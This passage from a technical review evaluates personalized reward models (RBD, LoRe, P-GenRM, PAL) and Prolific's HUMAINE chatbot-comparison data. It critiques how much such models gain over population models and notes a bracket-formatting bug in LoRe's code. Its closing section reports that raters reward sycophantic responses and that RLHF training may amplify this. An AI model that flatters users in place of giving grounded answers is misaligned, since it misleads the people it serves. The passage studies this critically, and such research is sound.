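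The best method, Personalized RM, gives each user a learned list of numbers that the reward model takes as input along with the prompt. It beat the population model by 37 points on P-SOUPS (86% vs. 49%) and by 14 points on PersonalLLM (88% vs. 74%), but by only 4 points on TL;DR (68% vs. 64%). It beat an existing reward model that had no training on TL;DR by only 3 points there (68% vs. 65%). When both were trained on 1,000 choices instead of 35,000, Personalized RM got 57% on TL;DR and the population model got 59%.

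Dong and colleagues attribute these differences to the room for personalization, which is the gap between the population model's accuracy and the limit set by each user's own consistency. On 98% of the pairs in P-SOUPS and 27% of those in TL;DR, at least 30% of users disagreed with the majority. The simulated users in P-SOUPS are also perfectly consistent, so their limit is 100%. The limit for the TL;DR annotators is unknown because the dataset has no repeated judgments to measure their consistency.

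Averages can hide a large benefit for a few users. One of the eight simulated users in PersonalLLM often disagreed with the rest, and the population model predicted only 35% of its choices. Personalized RM raised this to 57%, and a separate model trained only on that user's choices reached 71%. Training on all users' choices seems to have pulled predictions for this user toward the majority.

The contrast between real and constructed users is even larger for PAL, which describes each user as a mixture of a few typical users. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on a version of TL;DR in which a rule replaced the annotators' judgments, so that most users preferred the longer summary and a minority the shorter one. With ten choices from each new user, PAL was right 91.6% of the time, compared with 55.4% for a non-personal model. When Lee and colleagues ran PAL on the annotators'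 real choices, with 50 from each new user, it was right 59.1% of the time, compared with 59.0% for the population model. The two tests used different underlying language models, but that is unlikely to explain why the gain fell from 36 points to 0.1.

### P-GenRM: a gain on real users, from several sources

P-GenRM is a language model that reads some of a user's past choices, writes a description of her and a list of scoring criteria, and then scores the answers. It does not use numerical weights. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested it on real choices from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots. The test data had been filtered to keep difficult examples from users whose preferences looked highly personal. The table gives accuracy for models with 8 billion parameters.

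| Model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Population model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| VPL | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| PAL | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, averaging 16 ratings for the user and 8 based on similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |

P-GenRM outperformed the population model by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.1 on PRISM. With models of 70 billion parameters, the gains were 2.3 and 2.8 points. Its gains over other personal models were larger, at 7 to 15 points, because VPL and PAL did much worse than the population model.

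The population model learned from the unfiltered version of the data and, unlike P-GenRM, gives a score without writing any reasoning first. Some of P-GenRM's advantage may therefore come from reasoning about the answers rather than from knowing the user. Accuracy can also rise without further personal information. On PRISM, generating 32 ratings from the same user's history and averaging them raised accuracy from 65.3% to 67.7%.

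The researchers also replaced the user's own history with the histories of eight similar users, and accuracy on PRISM fell to 57.7%. The user's history clearly affects P-GenRM's predictions. But 57.7% is well below the population model's 63.3%, so most of the fall reflects the harm from using other people's histories. A better baseline would be a version of P-GenRM trained in the same way without any user's history, which would show how much the history adds.

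### Gains compared

The next table lists the main comparisons with a population model. Where researchers tested both familiar and new users, it shows the average of the two, except for PAL, where it shows only new users.

| Model and data | Users | Choices per user | Population model | Personal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL, TL;DR relabelled by length (Chen and colleagues) | Built to disagree | 10 | 55.4% | 91.6% |
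| Personalized RM, P-SOUPS (Dong and colleagues) | Built to disagree | Thousands | 49% | 86% |
| Personalized RM, PersonalLLM (Dong and colleagues) | Simulated | Thousands | 74% | 88% |
| Variational Reward Factorization, PersonalLLM (Lee and colleagues) | Simulated | 9 or 45 | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Personalized RM, TL;DR (Dong and colleagues) | 5 annotators | Thousands | 64% | 68% |
| Variational Reward Factorization, TL;DR (Lee and colleagues) | 40 annotators | 50 or 150 | 60.9% | 62.9% |
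| Variational Reward Factorization, PRISM (Lee and colleagues) | 1,246 participants | About 9 | 60.1% | 61.8% |
| P-GenRM, filtered PRISM (Zhang and colleagues) | Real participants | Part of their history | 63.3% | 65.3% |

Gains range from 5 to 37 points for simulated users and from about 2 to 4 for real ones. Real people make noisier choices and agree with one another more, which leaves less for a personal model to predict. The rows for real users give the gain for the best method in each comparison, and several other methods did no better than the population model.

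### Why the weights can't show how much is individual

A user's weights combine her personal taste with the preferences she shares with other people. Ana's weight of 0.8 on detail therefore doesn't show whether she likes detail more than other people do.

Subtracting the average weights from each user's own separates the two parts:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_k \bar w_k\,\phi_k(x,y) + \sum_k (w_{uk}-\bar w_k)\,\phi_k(x,y).$$

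Even then, the size of the deviations doesn't measure how much is individual, because many sets of weights make the same predictions. Shenfeld and colleagues note that we can transform the shared functions in any reversible way and undo the change in the weights. If we multiply every detail score by 10 and divide every weight on detail by 10, the predictions stay the same, but the variance of those weights between users falls by a factor of 100.

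We can also mix the functions by replacing detail and warmth with their sum and their difference (detail minus warmth). Ana's weights become 0.6 and 0.2, and Ben's become 0.6 and −0.4. Their scores for every answer stay the same, but they now differ only in their weight on the second function, whereas before they differed on both.

The two sums of scores don't have these problems, because neither changes when we rescale or mix the functions. A researcher can therefore measure what the personal deviations add by comparing one trained model's predictions with and without the second sum, as Eldagla and colleagues do.

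## Reward Basis Decomposition: testing what the personal part adds

Eldagla and colleagues designed Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD) to switch off the personal part of a trained reward model and see whether its predictions got worse. They found no reliable difference when predicting real people's choices. How much this result shows depends on whether RBD would have detected personal taste if it were there.

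### LoRe's weights can't be negative

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the model that RBD adapts. LoRe starts with an existing reward model called Skywork, which turns a prompt and an answer into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the text. LoRe keeps Skywork fixed and learns a few reward functions that all users share, each of which is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers. It also learns a weight on each function for each user. We can picture each function as a direction in the space of embeddings, where an answer scores higher the further it lies in that direction.

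In LoRe, a user's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so her reward is a weighted average of the shared functions. Suppose there is only one function, detail, and answer A scores one unit higher on it than answer B. Every user then has a weight of 1 on detail, so LoRe gives everyone a 73% chance of picking A, including a user who hates detail. To represent her, LoRe needs a second function that rewards brevity, which can then receive all her weight.

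RBD allows negative weights. A user with a weight of 1 on detail has a 73% chance of picking A, and one with a weight of −1 has a 27% chance, so a single function can represent both. Eldagla and colleagues tested this with simulated users who often had opposite tastes. With one function, LoRe predicted 50.9% of held-out choices and RBD predicted 89.0%. LoRe needed two functions to reach 88.8%.

### Splitting the weights

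RBD writes each user's weights as a population term $\bar w$, which is the same for everyone, plus a deviation $\delta_u$:

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w + \delta_u) = e(x,y)^\top V\bar w + e(x,y)^\top V\delta_u.$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is the embedding, and the columns of $V$ are the shared directions. The product $V\bar w$ is a single direction that gives the population's score for any answer, and $V\delta_u$ is the direction in which user $u$ differs from the population.

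Eldagla and colleagues fit all of this at once. They search for the values that make everybody's recorded choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry formula, while keeping two penalties small:

$$\lambda_{\text{pop}}\,\lVert V\bar w\rVert^2 + \lambda_\delta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N}\lVert V\delta_u\rVert^2.$$

The first penalty limits the length of the population direction, and the second limits the average squared length of the $N$ personal ones. By shrinking the personal directions, the second penalty pulls each user toward the population, whereas PReF pulls her weights toward zero. A user with many pairs counts for more in the fit but has the same penalty, so RBD shrinks her personal direction less.

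The second penalty also determines what counts as personal. Without it, we could move a preference that all users share from $\bar w$ into every user's deviation without changing any prediction. When $\lambda_\delta$ is much larger than $\lambda_{\text{pop}}$, fitting the model puts the shared preference in $\bar w$, because repeating it in every deviation would incur a larger penalty.

Both penalties apply to directions and not to the weights themselves, so they stay the same if we rescale or mix the shared functions.

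Eldagla and colleagues chose the two strengths by trying values from 0.001 to 10 on choices set aside for tuning. They settled on 0.01 for the population term and 10, the largest value tried, for the deviations. RBD therefore did slightly better when it could hardly depart from the population, although results differed by only about 0.1 percentage points across settings.

### Setting every deviation to zero

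The main test used 200 people from Community Alignment who each supplied at least 50 preference pairs in English. The median person supplied 225 pairs, from about 75 choices. Eldagla and colleagues set aside 20% of conversation turns for tuning and another 20% for the final test. Holding out whole turns matters because the three pairs from a turn share the same chosen answer, so training on two of them would make the third easier to predict.

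They then compared the full model with the same model after setting every $\delta_u$ to zero.

| Model | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Skywork, with no further training | 64.0% |
| LoRe, five or more functions | 60.8% |
| RBD, five or more functions | 67.0% |

RBD beat Skywork by 3.0 points. Setting the deviations to zero, which removes everything the model learned about individuals, lowered its accuracy by only 0.07 points (±0.19 across runs), or roughly six of the about 9,000 test pairs. The 3.0-point gain therefore came from learning what these 200 people prefer in general. A researcher who compared RBD only with Skywork could easily have credited the gain to personalization.

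LoRe did worse than the untrained Skywork model because it memorised its training data. It predicted 99.5% of the training choices but only 61% of new ones, while RBD predicted 72.5% and 67%. Memorising is easy here because eight reward functions of 4,096 numbers each contain about 33,000 adjustable values, and the 200 users supplied only about 27,000 training pairs. Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe without its optional penalty, the setting they considered most favourable to it.

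RBD's personal part also failed the second test, which replaces a user's own direction with a randomly chosen stranger's. On both Community Alignment and PRISM, the stranger's direction predicted the user's choices about as well as the user's own did.

Comparisons within one fit are more trustworthy than the absolute accuracies. In a separate fit to the same 200 people, the population direction scored 70.5%. Eldagla and colleagues do not explain the difference between the fits, which is many times larger than any personal contribution they measured.

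### Giving the deviations a better chance

A strong penalty on the personal deviations could have suppressed real differences between people. In a larger fit to 941 people, each person's direction was nearly the same as the population's, so deleting the deviations could hardly have changed the predictions. Eldagla and colleagues therefore repeated the main test with the penalty strength $\lambda_\delta$ ranging from 0 to 16. The deviations made no clear difference at any strength tested, and with no penalty they contributed −0.12 points (±0.24).

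Early stopping may have kept the deviations small even in the unpenalised run. With $\lambda_\delta=0$, nothing in the objective keeps shared preferences in $\bar w$, so we might expect performance to fall sharply when the deviations are deleted. It didn't, which suggests the deviations were still small when training ended. RBD stops training once its performance on the tuning data levels off, and this can restrain a model much as a penalty does.

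Users who supplied more data showed no gain either, whether Eldagla and colleagues looked at the 141 with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250. They also ran RBD with a single direction, which reverses the population's predictions for any user whose total weight is negative. This happened in 13 of 1,000 fits, too few to affect the average.

The last check resembles adapting a chatbot to a new user. The researchers learned the shared directions and the population term from 140 people, held both fixed, and fitted only a deviation for each of 60 other people.

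| Pairs from each new user | Population direction only | With a fitted deviation | Difference (spread over three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 (±1.3) |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 (±1.0) |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 (±0.4) |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 (±0.3) |

With only three runs, the loss at five pairs is hard to distinguish from zero, but there was no gain at any amount of data tested. Five pairs may come from as few as two choices, so a deviation fitted to them will be mostly noise, and the penalty was presumably too weak to correct for that.

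The frozen directions may also have put the new users at a disadvantage. If the first 140 people's deviations were close to zero, RBD probably learned few directions on which people differ. A new user's deviation can only combine directions that RBD has already learned, and few of those would have helped describe how that user differs from others.

### Two groups of raters, almost the same predictions

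Hönekopp found that groups can agree closely even when their members don't, and RBD's population direction behaves similarly. Eldagla and colleagues split their 941 people into two halves and fitted a population direction to each. On held-out choices by the second half, the first half's direction was 67.0% accurate and the second half's own was 67.2% accurate. The two directions' scores for those pairs had a correlation of 0.92.

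Yet the cosine between the two directions was only 0.37, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Many directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions give nearly the same scores to real answers, because real answers vary much more in some dimensions than in others. Two users with the same taste can also have quite different directions, so researchers who want to know how alike two users are should compare their predicted choices.

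The population direction that Eldagla and colleagues learned from PRISM did not transfer well to Community Alignment. It predicted 59.8% of choices there, compared with 63.6% for Skywork on the same split. The datasets differ in their raters, prompts and how the answers were written, and any of these differences could explain the result. A personal deviation measured from the PRISM direction would therefore mean something different from one measured from the Community Alignment direction.

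Eldagla and colleagues also tried to identify which qualities the population direction rewards. They had a language model write pairs of answers that differed in one quality, such as confidence or formatting, and used the average difference between the embeddings as the direction for that quality. The population direction pointed slightly toward confidence, helpfulness, fluency, diversity and formatting, with cosines between 0.05 and 0.08. The accuracy results don't rely on these labels, which depend on which model wrote the examples. Given the same instructions, two models produced weakly opposed directions for "repetition" (a cosine of −0.25).

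### Planting tastes to see whether RBD finds them

A method that can't detect personal taste will find none even when raters have it. Eldagla and colleagues therefore tested RBD on data in which they had planted personal tastes.

In the first of these positive controls, a language model wrote 20 answers to each of 60 prompts, making each answer high or low in one of ten qualities. Each of 60 simulated users liked some of the qualities and disliked others, and always picked the answer that scored higher in total on those likes and dislikes. The researchers left out pairs on which a user was nearly indifferent. All the users judged the same answers, because if each had judged answers written to her own taste, one shared direction could have predicted the choices by separating those answers from the rest. The researchers also tested on new prompts, so that memorising the winning answers wouldn't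 help RBD.

In one run, a single direction shared by all users predicted 52.2% of the held-out choices, while a user's own direction predicted 91.1%. Over four runs, a user's own direction was on average 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's. The same comparison had shown a difference of about zero for the real users in both datasets.

The second control used PRISM's real embeddings, with about as little data per person as PRISM provides. The researchers picked a random direction to represent a new quality and split the participants into two groups. They removed any existing preference along that direction, then shifted the embeddings so that one group appeared to like the quality and the other to dislike it. A strength of 0.5 means the shift was half as long as the typical difference between two answers' embeddings.

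| Strength of planted taste | RBD | User's own direction | One direction for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9% | 54.2% | 57.3% |
| 0.5 | 82.7% | 87.7% | 57.3% |
| 4.0 | 82.6% | 89.8% | 53.2% |

RBD's accuracy rose from about 54% to 83%, and planting a taste for confidence or fluency gave similar results. Fifteen pairs per person are therefore enough to recover some tastes.

But these planted tastes were very strong. If the difference between two embeddings were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the part along each dimension would be 1/64 of its length. A shift of half the length is 32 times that. The researchers report no strengths between 0 and 0.5, so we don't know how weak a taste RBD could detect on PRISM.

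The first control, too, is an easier test than it looks. RBD predicted 89% of the simulated users' choices with a single direction, so most of the planted disagreement was between users who liked something and users who disliked it. The simulated users also made no random choices. Real raters' tastes are probably weaker and more varied, and noise in their choices partly hides them.

RBD was also poor at telling the planted users apart. In a related set of simulations, Eldagla and colleagues checked whether each user's fitted direction was closer to her own planted taste than to anyone else's. With RBD, this was true for only about half of the users, though that was 16 percentage points better than LoRe. A model can predict choices well and still confuse users with similar tastes, because those users mostly choose alike. But RBD often confused users even when their tastes were strong and free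 of noise, so a fitted direction may not reliably describe a particular person.

### The formatting fault in LoRe

Bose and colleagues had reported a large gain from personalization on PRISM. With about four examples from each person, LoRe correctly predicted 71.0% of choices, compared with 62.5% for a population model. It did equally well for people in its training data and for new people.

When Eldagla and colleagues ran the code that Bose and colleagues had released, they found a fault in how it prepared the data. The code stored the chosen answer as ordinary text and the rejected answer as a list in the programming language Python. The model therefore read a chosen answer as

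`Your yeast may be old.`

and a rejected one as

`['Your yeast may be old.']`

Every rejected answer had brackets and quotation marks in both the training and test data. A model could predict nearly every choice by preferring the answer without brackets, and LoRe's accuracy was about 98%. After Eldagla and colleagues gave both answers the same format, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than Skywork alone.

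The brackets predicted choices equally well for every user, so the 98% accuracy did not come from modeling personal taste. LoRe's reward functions had all converged on the direction that detects the brackets. Setting the personal deviations to zero would have left the accuracy almost unchanged, a result that should have made a researcher suspicious of such a high figure.

Eldagla and colleagues corrected two smaller faults at the same time. In 151 of 12,999 turns there was no rejected answer, and the code had used an empty pair of brackets instead. The code had also taken Skywork's reward direction from the wrong part of the network for an optional penalty meant to keep LoRe close to that direction.

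The formatting fault doesn't fully explain the published results. The released code gives 98%, but Bose and colleagues reported 71.0%. Their population model would also have learned to spot the brackets if it had used the same faulty data, but it scored 62.5%, close to the 63.3% that Eldagla and colleagues get for a population direction on corrected data. The published figures may have come from a different version of the code or the data, but neither paper settles this.

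Bose and colleagues presented LoRe as a poster at a 2025 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. They do not appear to have published a correction or a reply. Eldagla and colleagues say that, in private correspondence, Bose's team attributed the discrepancy to the preprocessing fault.

Two other groups have tested LoRe against a population model. One was Lee and colleagues, and the other proposed a competing method in *One Adapts to Any* (2026). The table shows their results beside the original ones. Each annotator in the training data for TL;DR (the Reddit summaries) supplied 100 pairs.

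| Tested by | PRISM: population model | PRISM: LoRe | TL;DR: population model | TL;DR: LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | 62.5% | 71.0% | 60.0% | 65.6% |
| *One Adapts to Any* | 64.4% | 63.0% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| Lee and colleagues | 60.1% | 60.0% | 59.5% | 61.3% |

LoRe's advantage on PRISM disappeared in both of the later tests. A small advantage remained on TL;DR, where each new annotator supplied 50 pairs for fitting the weights. Both groups that ran the tests were promoting their own methods and had less reason to tune LoRe well, but only very poor tuning would erase an 8.5-point gain in both tests.

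### How much the null result rules out

On Community Alignment, RBD's estimate of the personal contribution is precise enough that even half a point would probably have stood out from the variation between runs. This rules out a useful average gain only for models that add a personal direction to fixed Skywork embeddings and learn it from roughly 45 choices per person.

The choice of embeddings may matter a good deal. Skywork's developers trained it to predict what people in general prefer, so its embeddings may not preserve the qualities people disagree about. Barreto and colleagues seem to have had this problem with their simulated raters.

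The positive controls can't settle this, because both were built so that the embeddings contain the taste. In the PRISM control, the researchers added the taste to the embeddings directly. In the other, they computed each simulated user's choices from the embeddings. RBD's success shows that it can find a taste that lies along a direction in Skywork's embeddings, but real people's tastes may not lie along one.

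Researchers could answer this question by repeating the test with other embeddings, and the results so far are mixed. *One Adapts to Any* learns starting weights from all users, then adjusts them slightly for each person. With Skywork embeddings like those LoRe used, it predicted 64.9% of PRISM choices, half a point more than the population model. A newer version of Skywork raised this to 65.3%, but the paper does not report a population model trained on the newer embeddings. Lee and colleagues' gain of 1.7 points on PRISM, which may not all be personal, came from retraining a whole language model instead of leaving it fixed.

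A single direction also can't capture every kind of taste. It can represent a user who prefers longer answers or one who prefers shorter answers, but it can represent a user who prefers medium-length answers only if the embedding happens to contain a number that is high for those answers. A user who wants lists for recipes but plain paragraphs for advice about grief is similarly hard to represent.

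The result for PRISM is weaker than the one for Community Alignment because PRISM has much less data per person. RBD had a median of 15 held-out pairs for each participant and about as many to learn from. If the sampling variance of a person's estimated deviation is ten times the real variance between people, the shrinkage formula gives 1/11 as the best weight on her own data. Even that weight removes only 9% of the squared error that comes from treating her as an average user, so a weak but real taste could add almost nothing to the predictions.

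Eldagla and colleagues also measured only accuracy, which misses any taste too slight to change the predicted answer, like the first rater's in the bread dough example.

The sample may also have made personal taste harder to find. About two thirds of the comparisons in Community Alignment are not in English, and the English speakers who remain may resemble one another more than the full set of raters does. An average over 200 people can also hide a few whose preferences the population model predicts poorly, like the unusual simulated user in the study by Dong and colleagues.

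Eldagla and colleagues rightly limit their conclusion to what RBD can recover, noting that their results don't show that individual preferences are absent. They could make the result more informative with little computing time, since each fit takes about three minutes on an ordinary processor. They could plant tastes a tenth or a hundredth as strong in both datasets, add realistic noise to the choices, and find the point at which RBD stops detecting the tastes.

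## HUMAINE: a limit on predicting which answer a person picks

Eldagla and colleagues tested one kind of personal model on other researchers' data. Prolific, the company through which Kirk and colleagues recruited PRISM's participants, tested several other kinds on its own data. It also found that knowing the rater hardly helped predict which answer she would pick, but that there were lasting differences in how people reach a decision.

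The data come from HUMAINE, a continuing study in which members of the public compare chatbots. A participant chooses a topic and writes messages that go to two anonymous models at once. After at least three exchanges, she picks the better model, or calls a tie, on each of four dimensions: task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation flowed, and trust and ethics. She then does the same for the models overall. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers data through June 2026, reports on 51 models and 23,707 participants in the UK and US. The participants cast 50,769 decisive votes, meaning overall judgments that were not ties.

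*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the study's design and an earlier ranking of 28 models. All three authors work for Prolific, but the paper appeared at a major machine learning conference. The results on prediction, judging style and flattery appear only in Prolific's report, which gives few details of its methods. The company keeps the conversations private, so outside researchers can't easily check these results.

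Prolific also sells access to participants. Its sales page *Personalization needs real human preference* offers developers preference data for personalizing chatbots and cites HUMAINE as scientific support. Prolific benefits if developers believe that software can't predict human judgments. But the finding that a rater's history hardly helps predict their choices doesn't obviously help Prolific sell data for personalization.

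### Where prediction stopped

Prolific measured each response's length, structure, hedging and sycophancy, and had a language model score its quality. It then trained models to predict the overall winner from these features. The best models were right about 66% of the time. Tuning and other adjustments changed this by no more than half a percentage point, and models that used sentence embeddings instead were right about 59% of the time.

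Accuracy was the same for raters who were not in the training data. The 66% is therefore what a population model can achieve, close to the 60 to 67% that population models reached on PRISM and Community Alignment.

The figure depends on which responses people compared. Petrova and colleagues used an algorithm that pairs models when the winner is hardest to predict. This produces a reliable ranking sooner, but it also makes many of the comparisons close, much like those in Hönekopp's middle half of faces. Prolific found that the measured difference in quality was more than twice as large when the winner was clear.

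It also depends on the predictor. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on the same 376 decisive human votes between answers to general prompts. A proprietary model predicted 74.2% of them correctly and a public one 59.6%. HUMAINE's votes are different, so the proprietary model might not beat 66% on them. But a better predictor may still be possible even though several have failed, and the attempts Prolific describes don't include fine-tuning a language model on its votes.

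### Three attempts to do better

In one attempt, a language model read both responses and predicted the winner directly. Prolific also tried giving the model the rater's past reasoning. Accuracy changed by about one point, but the report gives a single figure for both versions, so we can't tell how much of the change came from adding that reasoning.

Prolific also tried mixture models, but they brought no improvement. These models assume that raters belong to a few hidden types with different preferences, and infer each rater's likely type from her votes.

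In the third attempt, a language model saw which response had won and explained why. Prolific turned the explanations into features, such as whether a response cites named sources, and had the responses scored again without revealing the winner. Using these blind scores lowered accuracy by 1.4 points; the original explanations had been persuasive only because the model already knew which response had won.

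This failure also casts doubt on Prolific's account of close calls. Prolific suggests that raters decide them on qualities its original features didn't cover, such as whether a response fits the user's situation or commits to a recommendation. But the discovered features included both, and they didn't help. Perhaps a language model can't detect whether an answer fits a stranger's situation, or perhaps these qualities matter less than Prolific thinks.

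Discovered features worked better in *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva and colleagues, 2026), where giving Community Alignment raters individual weights on such features improved prediction. Those raters had also each made far more comparisons than HUMAINE's.

### How much taste a few votes can reveal

HUMAINE has only about two decisive votes per person. Roughly 59% of raters made only one comparison, so they have no past votes to learn from. The other 9,681 averaged nearly four comparisons each, which leaves about three past votes for predicting another.

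In an invented example, half of all raters pick the more detailed response 65% of the time, and the other half pick the briefer one 65% of the time. A population model would be right 50% of the time, and a model given each rater's taste would be right 65% of the time. The table also includes a model that estimates each rater's taste from the majority of her last three votes.

| How often raters follow their taste | Population model | Taste guessed from three votes | Taste known |
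|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 56.5% | 65% |
| 55% | 50% | 50.7% | 55% |

Three votes are enough to detect the stronger taste, but the weaker one improves prediction by less than a point. Both would be harder to detect in HUMAINE, because raters choose their own topics and many pairs of answers don't differ much in detail. Prolific's results are therefore evidence against very strong tastes for the qualities it measured, but its methods could easily have missed a taste that improves prediction by a few points, which is about the gain other researchers report for real users.

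Prolific goes further and claims that people mostly agree about which response is better when they pick a winner. HUMAINE can't show this directly because, as in most of PRISM, no two people judged the same responses.

### What the remaining 34% contains

Prolific says the remaining 34% may come from a real signal it missed or from inconsistency in the raters. It plans to have the same people repeat the same comparisons to find out.

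Repeated choices would limit how much there is left to predict. If raters repeat their choices at an average rate $c$, then even a predictor that knew everything stable about each rater and each pair could only achieve an accuracy in the range

$$c \;\le\; \text{best possible accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2c-1}}{2}.$$

The ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 68% of their choices, which puts the best possible accuracy in predicting those choices between 68% and 80%. It is 68% if raters are certain about some pairs and choose at random on the rest, and 80% if they are equally unsure about every pair. If HUMAINE's raters were equally consistent, 66% accuracy would be between two and fourteen points below the best possible.

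Some of that gap could also be shared judgment that Prolific's features missed. Separating shared judgment from taste would require several people to judge the same pair. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) uses data in which many listeners compared the same two clips of synthetic speech. Where there was a clear majority, 88.7% of listeners agreed with it on clips with many audible faults, but only 76.4% did on clips from commercial systems. A population model can't be more accurate than always predicting the majority, so its maximum accuracy falls as the systems being compared become more alike.

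### Why a 65% factor does not explain 66% accuracy

Prolific offers another reason to think that 66% is a natural limit. It ran a factor analysis on participants' answers to the five rating questions, looking for underlying quantities that explain why the answers vary together. One factor explained 65% of the variance. Prolific interprets this factor as a general impression of which model was better and argues that a predictor can at best recover that impression. It says the match with 66% is "probably not a coincidence".

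But the two percentages measure different things. The factor analysis compares a rater's five answers with one another and never uses the conversation. If each rater tossed a coin once and used the result to answer all five questions, one factor would explain 100% of the variance, but nobody could predict the winner more than half the time.

Accuracy and variance explained are also on different scales. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%, while one factor explains 20% of the variance in five answers even when the answers are unrelated. If A and B win equally often and the model predicts each equally often, an accuracy of 66% corresponds to a correlation of 0.32 between prediction and choice. The model then explains only about 10% of the variance in choices, which is the square of that correlation.

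The factor's share of the variance also depends on how many questions the survey asks. If the answers to any two questions correlate at about 0.56, one factor explains 65% of the variance with five questions and 78% with two. Dropping three of the five questions would raise the share without making the winner easier to predict from the conversation.

### Differences in how people decide

Prolific found clearer individual differences when it ignored which model had won and looked at how a rater's five answers related to each other. It sorted 48,864 decisive votes into three groups. In a sweep, the rater favours their overall choice on every dimension, or on all but one, which is a tie. In a focus, the rater favours their overall choice on some dimensions and rates the others as ties. In a flip, the rater favours the other model on at least one dimension. The table shows an example of each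 for a rater who chose model A overall.

| Pattern | Task | Style | Flow | Trust | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | A | A | A | Tie | about 42% |
| Focus | Tie | A | Tie | Tie | about 41% |
| Flip | B | A | A | Tie | about 17% |

People tend to repeat their patterns across different topics and pairs of models. Among raters with at least two comparisons, a pattern recurred within the same person on average 2.7 times as often as chance would predict. This figure probably refers to the roughly 15 finer patterns that Prolific also identifies, since 2.7 times the 42% share of sweeps would exceed 100%. A pattern that makes up 7% of votes would then recur about 19% of the time, which makes it a weak guide to any single vote.

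Recurrence alone doesn't show that people weigh a response's qualities differently. A rater who rushes through the form and gives the same answer to every question will sweep every time, whatever she thinks of the responses. Like a scale habit, this pattern would be stable and personal, but it wouldn't reflect a preference about chatbots.

The patterns can't help predict the winner either, because Prolific identifies a vote's pattern from the rater's answers, which already include the winner. This is true even though Prolific reports that, for the pairs of models people compared most often, a model's share of wins differs by 25 to 40 percentage points between patterns.

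A rater's history was more useful for predicting whether she would call a tie. Adding her history raised the AUC from 0.56 to between 0.65 and 0.70, where guessing would give 0.5.

The formula that Petrova and colleagues use for ties shows why this doesn't help to predict the winner. If $\eta$ is A's advantage over B, the probabilities of each outcome are

$$p_A = \frac{e^{\eta}}{Z}, \qquad p_{\text{tie}} = \frac{\nu}{Z}, \qquad p_B = \frac{e^{-\eta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu.$$

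The parameter $\nu$ measures how readily people call ties. Petrova and colleagues estimate it for each rating question, but it could also be estimated for each rater. When two responses are equally good, a rater with $\nu = 0.22$ calls a tie 10% of the time, and one with $\nu = 1$ does so 33% of the time. But $p_A/p_B = e^{2\eta}$ for both raters, so when they do choose, they favour the same response by the same odds. Like her offset in PEBS, a rater's readiness to call ties therefore doesn't help predict which response she prefers.

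### Demographics

Prolific says that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge. The only specific 1% result in its report is for engagement, measured by how much raters wrote in optional comments. For sweeps, focuses and flips, the report gives a Cramér's V of about 0.05, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. Both results suggest that demographics are nearly useless for predicting a person's judging style, but neither measures how well demographics predict which answer that person picks.

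Demographics had a more visible effect on model rankings. Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

These results are compatible because small differences between groups can reorder closely matched models. If 52% of younger people prefer model A and 52% of older people prefer model B, the two groups rank the models in opposite orders. But knowing a person's age lets us predict their choice with only 52% accuracy, up from 50%.

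### A shared preference for flattery

HUMAINE's votes also suggest that a preference can be common without being desirable. Prolific used a language model to score responses for sycophancy and found that the more sycophantic response won more often. Each standard deviation of difference in sycophancy multiplied the odds of winning by 1.33. After Prolific adjusted for each model's overall strength, the multiplier was 1.12 (uncertainty range 1.10 to 1.15).

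An odds ratio of 1.12 means that the more sycophantic of two otherwise equal responses wins about 53% of the time. The odds ratio for achieving the user's goal was 1.28, a win rate of about 56%, so raters rewarded usefulness more than flattery. But sycophancy had almost no correlation with achieving the goal, and its effect didn't change when Prolific controlled for goal achievement. Raters also slightly disfavoured responses whose confidence better matched the evidence, with an odds ratio of 0.91.

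Prolific attributes about 60% of the pooled sycophancy effect to weak models that happen to be sycophantic. This seems backwards, because if weaker models flattered more, the flattering response would more often come from the model likely to lose, and pooling the votes would make flattery look less rewarding. The odds ratio instead fell from 1.33 to 1.12 after the correction, which implies that the more sycophantic models were stronger on average. The 1.12 doesn't depend on Prolific's explanation, but the contradiction is a reason to want a fuller account of the analysis.

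Some of what the language model scored as sycophancy may also have been justified. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that, in three other preference datasets, people's preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Prolific says it measured ungrounded praise, though it acknowledges that its scores are only proxies.

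The average doesn't show how widely people share the preference, either. An odds ratio of 1.12 could mean that everyone likes flattery a little, or that a quarter of raters have an odds ratio of about 1.57 and the rest are indifferent. A population model would learn to reward flattery in both cases. Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how training can magnify such a reward, while *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) finds that much of models' sycophancy is present before preference training.

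In a personal model, someone indifferent to flattery would have a deviation against it. If she had cast only two votes, shrinkage would remove most of that deviation.

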